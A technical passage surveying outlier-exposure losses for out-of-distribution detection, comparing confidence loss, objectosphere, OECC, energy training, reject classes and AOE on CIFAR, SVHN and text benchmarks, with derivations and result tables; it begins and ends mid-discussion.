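For the same outlier, $H(p)$ is 0.50 and the gradient on the top logit is 0.37, less than half of 0.81. The difference grows with confidence:

| Top class | Each other class | $H(U;p)$ | Gradient of $H(U;p)$ on the top logit | Gradient of $-H(p)$ on the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 9% | 2.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 91% | 1% | 4.15 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
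| 99.1% | 0.1% | 6.22 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 99.91% | 0.01% | 8.29 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Near the uniform distribution, the gradients of the entropy and of $H(U;p)$ are almost the same. As the top probability approaches 1, the entropy gradient vanishes, while the gradient of $H(U;p)$ approaches 0.9. Maximising entropy directly therefore has little effect on the outliers that the network classifies most confidently, which are the ones that most need correcting.

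This matters less on labelled data, where the aim is only to make the output slightly less confident. Pereyra and colleagues compared their confidence penalty with label smoothing, which is equivalent to adding $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$ to the loss on labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 6.77% with the penalty and 6.89% with label smoothing. Outlier training often starts from a trained classifier that is already very confident on some outliers, so it benefits more from a gradient that does not vanish at high confidence.

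### Early tests with a single outlier set

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, introduced the term "confidence loss" and used the KL form. They first trained on real outliers from a single dataset and scored test images by MSP. The figures below show the percentage of outliers that the detector catches while accepting 95% of ID images.

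| Training data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 |

A house-number classifier trained with photographs of animals and vehicles as outliers detected other photographs almost perfectly. When the two datasets were swapped, the classifier learned to detect house numbers but got slightly worse at detecting the photographs in Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. A network can satisfy the outlier term by learning what house numbers look like, which doesn't help it detect a photograph of a bedroom. Classification accuracy rose by about 0.4 points in both cases. Lee and colleagues responded to the detection failure by training a generator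 to produce outliers close to the in-distribution data.

### Shrinking the features of outliers

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) arrived at the same outlier term while working on open-set recognition, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. Their entropic open-set loss uses cross-entropy on known classes and $H(U;p)$ on outliers, with no coefficient to weight one against the other. They also noticed that networks tend to produce feature vectors with smaller norms for unfamiliar inputs, and designed a second loss to increase the difference.

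Length is relevant because of how the logits are computed. If the last layer has no bias terms, the logit for class $k$ is $f_k = W_k \cdot F$, where $F$ is the feature vector and $W_k$ is the class's weights. When $F$ is zero, all the logits are zero and the softmax is uniform, so a zero vector minimises the outlier term.

However, long feature vectors can also minimise the loss. With 1,024 features and ten classes, at least 1,014 independent directions in feature space leave every logit at zero. A long vector in one of these directions gives a uniform output, but a small change in its direction can make the output far from uniform. Suppose the class weights have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If a feature vector of length 100 tilts by 3° towards one class, that class's logit rises to 5.2 and its probability to 95%. With a vector of length 2, the same tilt raises the probability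 to only 11%.

The objectosphere loss removes these fragile solutions by adding a penalty on length to the entropic open-set loss $J_E$:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|F(x)\|,\,0)^2 & \text{for a known class} \\ \|F(x)\|^2 & \text{for an outlier} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ weights the length penalty rather than the outlier term. The loss pulls outlier features towards zero and pushes features of known classes out to a length of at least $\xi$. The loss for an outlier then has its only minimum at $F = 0$.

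Dhamija and colleagues measured both effects in a small digit classifier trained with handwritten letters as outliers. The table gives averages for the digits and for test outliers from other sources. The maximum possible entropy is 2.30.

| Loss | Entropy, digits | Entropy, outliers | Feature length, digits | Feature length, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.32 | 94.9 | 32.3 |
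| Entropic open-set | 0.05 | 1.98 | 50.1 | 1.5 |
| Objectosphere | 0.06 | 2.03 | 76.8 | 2.2 |

The entropic loss alone shortens the outlier features from 32.3 to 1.5. The extra penalty mainly restores some of the length that the digit features lost, which widens the gap between the two groups. It doesn't shorten the outlier features further.

In a harder test, Dhamija and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for the known classes, half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as training outliers and the other half as test outliers. At a threshold where the classifier accepted 10% of the test outliers, it accepted and correctly labelled 51% of known images with ordinary training, 59% with the entropic loss and 63% with the objectosphere loss. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature length raised the objectosphere figure to 66%. Training with an extra class for outliers gave 60%.

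On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training, at 62% against 65%, while the objectosphere loss with the length-based score reached 70%. These results support controlling the length, but the method adds two settings to choose, $\lambda$ and $\xi$.

### Outlier Exposure

In the OE paper, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the simple confidence loss and changed the outliers. They replaced single datasets and generated images with very large, varied collections. The procedure for CIFAR is:

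1. Train a Wide Residual Network on the labelled images for 100 epochs, where one epoch is a pass through the labelled training set.
2. Fine-tune the whole network for 10 more epochs with the outlier term added, using pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a starting learning rate a hundredth of the original one.
3. Use MSP as the detection score, as before.

Fine-tuning lasted ten passes through the labelled data, so the network used only around 1% of Tiny Images. For larger pictures, the outliers came from the full ImageNet collection, excluding the usual thousand classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the text classifiers for five epochs, then fine-tuned them for two with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and $\lambda = 1$. They chose the loss weights $\lambda$ early on, using artificial validation outliers.

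The results below are averages over eight to ten test outlier sets. The false-alarm columns show FPR95 for images and FPR90 for text, with OOD as the positive class. FPR90 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers.

| Training data | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
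| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts) | 42.4 | 4.9 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC (questions) | 43.5 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Some of this improvement carries over to inputs quite unlike the training outliers. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its false-alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters.

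The averages also include noise and computer-drawn shapes, which are easy to detect after OE. On the five photographic test sets alone, FPR95 falls from 40% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 53% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is smaller than the average gain in the table.

The benefit of OE varies widely on near-OOD data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, OE lowers FPR95 from 43.5% to 28.0%, whereas the rotation head barely changed it. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 falls only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and AUROC rises by 0.3 points. For the Places365 classifier, 69 scene categories missing from its training data remain very hard to detect, with an FPR95 of 87.3% before OE and 87.5% after it. A method with large average gains can therefore still bring no improvement on new classes that resemble the known ones.

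For a network trained this way, $-H(U;p)$ is a better OOD score than MSP. Suppose two ten-class outputs both have a top probability of 40%. One spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, while the other gives a second class 40% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over eight. The first is closer to the uniform target and so more likely to come from an outlier. MSP gives both the same score, but $H(U;p)$ is 2.5 for the first and 3.1 for the second. Switching from MSP to $-H(U;p)$ lowers FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365, with no further training. For CIFAR-10 the gain is only half a point.

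Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target itself. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and a uniform target trains the network to ignore the resemblance. They call this over-softening and argue that it reduces the separation between ID data and outliers. Their alternative target is the network's own prediction on the outlier, softened by a temperature $T$ that the network learns during training:

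$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(f(x')/T)$$

For the outlier with a top probability of 91%, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 51% for the top class and about 5% for each of the other classes. An infinite temperature gives OE's uniform target. A further term pulls the targets towards uniform to keep them from staying too confident.

Compared with OE, this lowered FPR95 by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on a 200-class ImageNet set. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by 9.1 points for far outliers but only 0.6 for near ones. If erased resemblance were the main reason OE struggles with near outliers, the gain should have been larger for them.

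### Density estimators and language models

A density estimator has no classes over which to spread probability. It learns how likely each image is under the training distribution, and an unlikely image counts as an outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, after training it on CIFAR-10. The OOD score is the image's negative log-likelihood, $\mathrm{nll}(x)$, divided by its number of pixels.

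The untreated model rated house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 images it had learned from. Its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. OE corrects the ranking with a margin loss on pairs of one ID image and one outlier:

$$\max\bigl\{0,\; n_{\text{pixels}} + \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\bigr\}$$

The loss is zero once the outlier's score is at least one unit per pixel higher than the ID image's. If the ID image scores 3 per pixel and the outlier 2, the loss is 2 per pixel. If the outlier scores 4.5, the loss is zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so outliers don't have to reach any particular likelihood.

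After two epochs of fine-tuning, the AUROC on SVHN rose to 75.8%, and the average over eight outlier sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. Detection was still poor at a strict threshold, where catching 95% of the SVHN house numbers meant also flagging 87% of the ordinary images.

Language models produce probabilities over a fixed list of possible next words or characters, so the uniform target works for them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on newswire text from the Penn Treebank, then fine-tuned them for five epochs to predict uniformly on Wikipedia text. The OOD score is the average number of bits per word or character. A uniform prediction over a vocabulary of 10,000 words scores 13.3 bits per word, far more than a good model scores on familiar text.

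The test outliers were emails, reviews, weblogs and other web text. FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model that predicts words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicts characters. The character model's AUROC still improved from 77.5% to 86.3%.

### Effects on classification accuracy

A detector is of limited use if retraining makes the classifier worse at its original job. The outlier term competes with the classification loss for the same features, and studies disagree about how much this lowers the classifier's accuracy. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Hendrycks and colleagues both compared fine-tuning with training from scratch, where the outliers are present from the first epoch. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

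| Study and training data | No outliers | OE, fine-tuned | OE, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 94.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 76.0 | – | 75.8 |

In these tests, the largest drop was about a quarter of a point, and one network improved by almost a point. Training from scratch also gave better detection than fine-tuning in both studies. Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 6.2% for CIFAR-10 when training from scratch, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning, but they used fine-tuning for their main experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

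Wu and colleagues nonetheless argue that the outlier term can harm the classifier, partly because it raises the logits of classes whose probability is below $1/K$. In the example above, it raises nine of the ten logits, although the outlier belongs to none of those classes. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the gradients of any loss on the probabilities sum to zero across the logits, and lowering the top logit has to raise others. The increase is a problem mainly for detectors that use the size of the logits as well as their differences.

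Their concern about features is harder to dismiss. In a two-class simulation, the outlier term moved outlier features from the edges of feature space towards the region between the classes, and some passed through areas occupied by familiar examples. The classifier then had to make confident predictions for familiar examples and uniform predictions for outliers with nearly the same features.

OE may reduce accuracy on familiar classes in unusual conditions more than the standard test sets show. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one without OE and one with it, using outliers from the 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD uses. OE improved detection on most sets of new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary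 test images.

A plausible reason is that a blurred or redrawn dog partly resembles the outliers, so the network moves towards a uniform output and tiny differences between the logits decide the label. The rotation head had the opposite effect on corrupted images in its own tests. Users who want a classifier to handle blur or new lighting should measure its accuracy on such images before adopting OE.

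Li and colleagues also make a conceptual objection. The network can only output known classes, so its uncertainty is about which class is right, whereas detecting outliers requires knowing whether any of them is. A familiar image can look uncertain simply because it is ambiguous between classes. The confidence loss partly separates the two cases, since an image that could be a cat or a dog gets an MSP of about 50%, while an outlier gets 10% if the network handles it as intended. This separation depends on the network recognising the outlier.

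### Effects on calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the root-mean-square calibration error, the typical gap between the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[(P(\text{correct} \mid c) - c)^2\bigr]}$$

where $c$ is the confidence. They tested on equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong. Before measuring, they adjusted the softmax temperature of each network on held-out ID data. OE reduced the error from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100.

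Even a uniform output is slightly overconfident in this test, because with ten classes the top probability can't fall below 10%, and the prediction on an outlier is never right. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rescaled the confidence $c$ to $(c - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this turns 10% into zero and leaves 100% unchanged. The rescaling reduced the CIFAR-10 error further, to 6.7%.

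Outliers make up half the test data, so the measure strongly rewards low confidence on them and shows little about how OE affects familiar inputs, where it can do harm. *OpenMix* (2023) reports that OE makes classifiers under-confident on images they classify correctly and makes confidence a worse guide to their mistakes. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person might then detect more outliers but miss more errors on familiar inputs.

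### Controlling confidence on familiar inputs

OE's loss has no term that directly controls average confidence on ID data. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add one. Their method, OECC, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\ln p_y] + \lambda_1\bigl(A - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\max_k p_k]\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{outliers}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl|\frac{1}{K} - p_k\Bigr|$$

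$A$ is the network's training accuracy. If the network is right on 98% of its training images but its average top probability has dropped to 90%, the middle term raises that average. If the average is above 98%, the term lowers it. Training accuracy is low at first, so Papadopoulos and colleagues train the classifier normally, fix $A$ at the accuracy it reaches, and then fine-tune with the full loss.

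The last term replaces $H(U;p)$ with the total distance between each probability and $1/K$. Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer it because it pulls every probability towards $1/K$ with equal force. The force is not equal on the logits, which are what the network adjusts. For the outlier with a top probability of 91%, the distance is 1.62 and its gradient on the top logit is $2 \times 0.91 \times 0.09 = 0.16$. At 99.91%, the gradient is 0.002. The term therefore has little effect on very confident outliers, as is also true of direct entropy maximisation.

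OECC still outperforms OE on average. With the same kind of network and the same outlier source, FPR95 falls from 9.5% to 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 28.9% for CIFAR-100. On 20 Newsgroups, FPR90 falls from 4.9% to 0.6%. OECC's image networks were also fine-tuned for longer, 15 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 30 for CIFAR-100 compared with 10 for OE, which may account for part of the gain.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested the outlier term without the confidence term:

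| Training data | Loss | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification only | 34.9 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | With outlier term | 8.9 | 96.7 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | With both terms | 6.6 | 98.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification only | 62.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | With outlier term | 26.8 | 91.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | With both terms | 28.9 | 91.8 | 73.1 |

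The outlier term alone lowers accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 and by more than four on CIFAR-100. Adding the confidence term recovers a little over half of the drop on CIFAR-10 and about two fifths of the drop on CIFAR-100. It also improves detection on CIFAR-10 but worsens FPR95 by two points on CIFAR-100.

Even with both terms, OECC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.8 points below the original classifier's, whereas fine-tuning with ordinary OE lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. OECC's own outlier term causes much of the damage that the confidence term repairs. OECC is therefore a better choice than OE when detection matters more than a point or two of accuracy.

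## Choosing among the outlier losses

A network can be trained to mark an outlier with a uniform output, a separate output for outliers, or the overall level of its logits. Most of these methods estimate how likely an input is to be ID, how clearly it belongs to one class, or both. How a score combines these quantities affects how well training on one kind of outlier carries over to others.

### Alternatives to a uniform target

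The simplest reject class is a single extra output that serves as the label for every training outlier. The detector can score an input by the probability of the reject class or by the highest probability among the known classes. In the OE paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a reject class performed worse than the confidence loss, even with the same kind of training outliers.

A binary output adds one logit, separate from the class softmax. A sigmoid turns this logit into a probability $b(x)$ that the input is ID. The loss is $-\ln b(x)$ for ID inputs and $-\ln(1-b(x))$ for outliers. Like the rotation head, this output can share the classifier's features.

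*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier and a binary output work better with shared features or as separate networks. On CIFAR-10, the binary output missed 19.6% of outliers with shared features and 23.5% without them. Sharing features also lowered the classifier's miss rate under MSP from 53% to 29%, even though the classifier's own loss involved no outliers.

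DeVries and Taylor's 2018 confidence branch is also an extra output between 0 and 1, but it learns to estimate the classifier's confidence from ID data alone. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on outliers too by adding $0.5\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\ln b(x)]$ to the loss, where $b(x)$ is now the branch's output. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 fell from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10, from 47.9% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

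The added term gives only a small gradient on the outliers where the branch's output is most wrong. If a sigmoid produces $b(x)$, the gradient of $\ln b(x)$ with respect to the branch's logit is $1-b(x)$. For an outlier with $b(x) = 0.99$, this is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the binary loss.

Energy training uses information that softmax discards. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

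and it is low when at least one logit is high. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −2.4 and the second an energy of 7.6. Energy can therefore distinguish an input that matches one class well from an input that matches every class badly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use energy as a post-hoc score, but note that ordinary training doesn't always leave a good gap between ID data and outliers. They therefore fine-tune the network with two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$:

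$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\ln p_y(x)] + \lambda\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Suppose the margins are −20 for ID images and −5 for outliers. An ID image with energy −12 is 8 above its margin and adds 64 to the energy terms. An outlier with the same energy is 7 below its margin and adds 49. An ID image with energy below −20 adds nothing, and neither does an outlier with energy above −5. Without margins, the network could keep lowering the loss forever by pushing the energies further apart.

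### What each loss estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each loss would produce with unlimited data and perfect training. Let $p(i|x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ is ID, given the mix of ID inputs and outliers in training. With $o$ standing for outliers,

$$p(i|x) = \left(1 + \frac{p(o)}{p(i)}\cdot\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}\right)^{-1}$$

If the two sources have equal weight and an image is three times as common in the ID data as among the outliers, $p(i|x)$ is 0.75. In the confidence loss, the outlier weight $\lambda$ corresponds to the ratio $p(o)/p(i)$.

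Let $p(k|x,i)$ be the true probability of class $k$ if $x$ is ID. For a single input, the expected confidence loss is then proportional to

$$-p(i|x)\sum_k p(k|x,i)\ln p_k \;-\; \bigl(1-p(i|x)\bigr)\sum_k \frac{1}{K}\ln p_k$$

Collecting the terms for each class gives $-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$, where

$$t_k = p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

The $t_k$ are positive and sum to 1, so the expression is a cross-entropy from $t$ to the network's output, which is lowest when $p_k = t_k$. The ideal prediction is therefore a mixture of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, with $p(i|x)$ as the mixing weight.

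With a reject class, the ideal probability of a known class $k$ is $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)$, and the reject class gets the remaining $1-p(i|x)$. The ideal binary output is $p(i|x)$.

For energy training, adding a constant to every logit changes the energy without changing the class probabilities, so the network can minimise the energy terms separately. The ideal energy lies between the margins, where these terms are proportional to

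$$p(i|x)\,(E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-p(i|x))\,(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$$

The minimum is at

$$E^* = p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-p(i|x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

This weighted average of the margins falls steadily as $p(i|x)$ rises. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so energy, the binary output and the reject-class probability would all give the same results in the ideal case. Scores based on the top known class can rank inputs differently.

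A ten-class network receives two inputs. Input A has $p(i|x) = 0.6$ and a top class probability of 0.9 if it is ID. For input B, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.68.

| Score | Input A | Input B | Rated more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary output, or 1 minus the reject-class probability | 0.600 | 0.800 | B |
| Top known class, with a reject class | 0.540 | 0.544 | B, barely |
| Top class, with the confidence loss | 0.580 | 0.564 | A |

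The last two rows differ because the confidence loss divides the outlier share of the probability among the known classes. Each class gains 0.04 for input A and 0.02 for input B, enough to reverse the order. With 100 classes, the gains shrink to 0.004 and 0.002, and the confidence loss also ranks B ahead of A.

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, $p(i|x)$ is the best score, and mixing in class confidence can only make the ranking worse. If they come from a different distribution, $p(i|x)$ may detect them poorly. The class probabilities then provide some evidence that does not depend on which outliers the network was trained on.

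The same analysis explains why density estimators can fail. A perfect density estimator ranks inputs the same way as a perfect binary classifier trained against uniform noise, and learning to reject noise teaches a network little about rejecting other unfamiliar inputs, such as images of house numbers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10, it detected uniform noise perfectly, but its AUROC on the other test sets was only 35% to 71%.

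The confidence loss can also make unfamiliar inputs indistinguishable from ambiguous familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin identifies the country, but the other is the same everywhere, so the correct output for the common side is uniform. If the training outliers are poker chips, the confidence loss trains the classifier to give them a uniform output too.

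With ten countries, the top class gets 10% for both the common side of a coin and a poker chip, so no amount of training can separate the two by their class probabilities. A binary output can separate them. A reject class also works, because the top known class then gets 10% for the coin and close to zero for the chip. This is an exact case of Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about which class fits differs from uncertainty about whether any class fits.

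### Results with matched training

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained these methods with the same Wide Residual Network, schedule and outliers. The outliers were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, a collection of web pictures. The exception was the energy network, which they fine-tuned from an ordinary classifier for only ten epochs.

The table shows FPR95 with ID as the positive class, so each figure is the percentage of outliers the detector missed. The means cover seven outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. The ordinary classifier and the energy network were each run once; the other figures are averages over five runs.

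| Training and score | CIFAR-10: mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100: mean | House numbers | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Confidence loss, MSP | 15.5 | 11.4 | 54.4 | 35.2 | 45.3 | 83.5 |
| Reject class, its own probability | 19.2 | 3.9 | 73.0 | 31.1 | 11.9 | 93.9 |
| Reject class, top known class | 16.0 | 8.5 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 40.1 | 83.4 |
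| Binary output alone | 20.5 | 5.3 | 77.2 | 32.2 | 13.4 | 95.1 |
| Binary output times top class | 16.3 | 8.8 | 57.1 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 83.3 |
| Energy | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 39.5 | 92.8 |

On average, the methods that train on outliers are within about five points of each other, and all are more than 30 points better than the ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that none is clearly the best choice. Contrary to the OE paper's finding, the reject class did about as well as the confidence loss when scored by its top known class.

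The averages combine very different results for near and far outliers. Scores that estimate only $p(i|x)$ detect house numbers very well but do badly on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the binary output missed 77% of CIFAR-100 images, while an ordinary classifier trained without outliers missed 60%. With the datasets swapped, every outlier method did worse than the ordinary classifier on near-OOD images.

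*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for energy training. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, energy training and OE both had AUROCs above 99% on three sets of mostly indoor and outdoor scenes. On Places365, energy training had an AUROC of only 68%, compared with 92% for OE.

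The theory suggests that $p(i|x)$ should work much better when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, as the training outliers. The binary output then missed 25% of CIFAR-100 images, down from 77%, and the confidence loss missed 26%.

The reverse happened when house numbers were the only training outliers. The binary output separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its average AUROC on other outliers was 58%. Multiplying the binary output by the top class probability raised the average to 90%, compared with 88% for the confidence loss.

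Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend scoring unknown outliers by the probability of the top known class in a classifier with a reject class, or by the equivalent product of a binary output and a class probability. Both scores also avoid the coin problem. The advice is sensible, although on CIFAR-100 the combined scores missed far more house numbers than the binary output did.

The equivalences hold only for the ideal solution. Energy and the binary output should rank inputs identically, but on CIFAR-100 energy missed 39.5% of house numbers and the binary output missed 13.4%. Some of the difference may arise because the energy training was shorter. Even with equal training, a finite network has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will extrapolate the same way under both losses.

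Unlike the confidence loss and the reject class, a binary output can learn from ID images without class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels for only a tenth of CIFAR-10 and used the other images only to train the binary output. It missed 28% of outliers, and the classifier that shared its features was 86.7% accurate. OE, trained on the labelled tenth alone, missed 86% of outliers and was 72.5% accurate.

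### Do uniform targets erase useful information?

Bitterwolf and colleagues take the uniform target as given and ask what it leads the network to estimate. Wan and colleagues object to the target itself, and their method, AOE, replaces it with the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature $T$. The loss on an outlier has two parts:

$$D\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f/T),\,U\bigr) + D\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f),\,\mathrm{softmax}(f/T)\bigr)$$

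$D$ measures the difference between two distributions, for example by KL divergence. The first part of the loss pulls the softened target towards uniform, and the second pulls the network's prediction towards the softened target. In joint training, the whole loss updates both the network and $T$. In alternating training, the first part updates only $T$, which then stays fixed while the network learns from the softened target. The detector doesn't use $T$ at test time.

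Softer targets make the gradients smaller. For the outlier with a top probability of 91%, a fixed temperature of 2 lowers the gradient on the top logit from 0.81 to 0.40.

Wan and colleagues support their objection with a bound on the separation $\Delta$, which is the average MSP of ID inputs minus that of outliers. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ be the average gaps between the two highest logits for ID inputs and outliers, and let $v_o^2$ be the variance of the gap for outliers. Then

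$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - g(\mu_o) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g'(\mu_o)\,v_o^2 + R, \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}}$$

Here $g(t)$ is the top probability when the highest logit exceeds all the others by $t$, $g'$ is its slope, and $R$ is the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues interpret the variance term as a penalty for shrinking the gap on outliers too far.

The formula doesn't support that reading. With ten classes and a variance of 1, reducing the average gap from 2 to 1 reduces the amount subtracted, from 0.57 to 0.32. If every outlier gets a uniform output, the gap and its variance are both zero, and the formula subtracts only $1/K$, the smallest possible amount. The remainder $R$ also includes an approximation error from the variance term, so it may not be small. In any case, an upper bound on the separation doesn't guarantee that any method reaches it.

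Uniform targets could still damage the features that ID images need. The bound does not model this, so the case for AOE depends on its experiments. Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the OpenOOD benchmark and measured FPR95 with MSP as the score. They describe ID as the positive class, although OpenOOD v1.5 counts OOD as positive.

| Training data | Test outliers | OE | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
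|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.84 | 17.44 | 18.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.13 | 10.62 | 11.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.73 | 30.09 | 30.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.82 | 46.12 | 45.71 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.55 | 50.83 | 50.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.18 | 33.08 | 34.61 |

The headline gains over OE use whichever version of AOE did better on each test. For CIFAR-100, the 0.64-point gain on near outliers comes from joint training, and the 9.11-point gain on far outliers comes from alternating training. Anyone who must pick one version in advance would get slightly smaller gains, though joint training still beats OE in every row.

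Replacing the targets with random ones, which contain no information about resemblance, tests the objection more directly. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, random soft targets lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, more than half of the gain from joint training. Much of that gain may therefore come from avoiding exactly uniform targets, whatever replaces them. Resemblance may matter more on CIFAR-10, where random soft targets helped slightly on near outliers and hurt slightly on far ones, while AOE improved both.

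The large gain on CIFAR-100 also depends on the network. Switching from OE to AOE lowered FPR95 on far outliers only from 36.3% to 35.0% with a Wide Residual Network, and from 52.3% to 50.2% with a DenseNet, another standard image classifier. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a Wide Residual Network while keeping uniform targets helped more than switching from OE to AOE.

AOE is easy to try because it adds only one learned number to OE and no computation at test time. But the results don't show that uniform targets are a serious flaw in general. Wan and colleagues expect little advantage when the training outliers are far from all the known classes, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform.

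### Reconstruction in feature subspaces

Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, trains the features themselves and computes its detection score from them. It finds the directions along which ID features vary most, and does the same for outlier features. Each set of directions spans a subspace, a flat slice of the full feature space. An input should be easy to reconstruct from its own group's subspace and hard to reconstruct from the other.

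The method first scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts the average for the group concerned. If $\hat z_j$ is the result for group $j$ and the columns of $U_j$ are that group's $k$ directions, all of length 1 and at right angles, then the reconstruction error is

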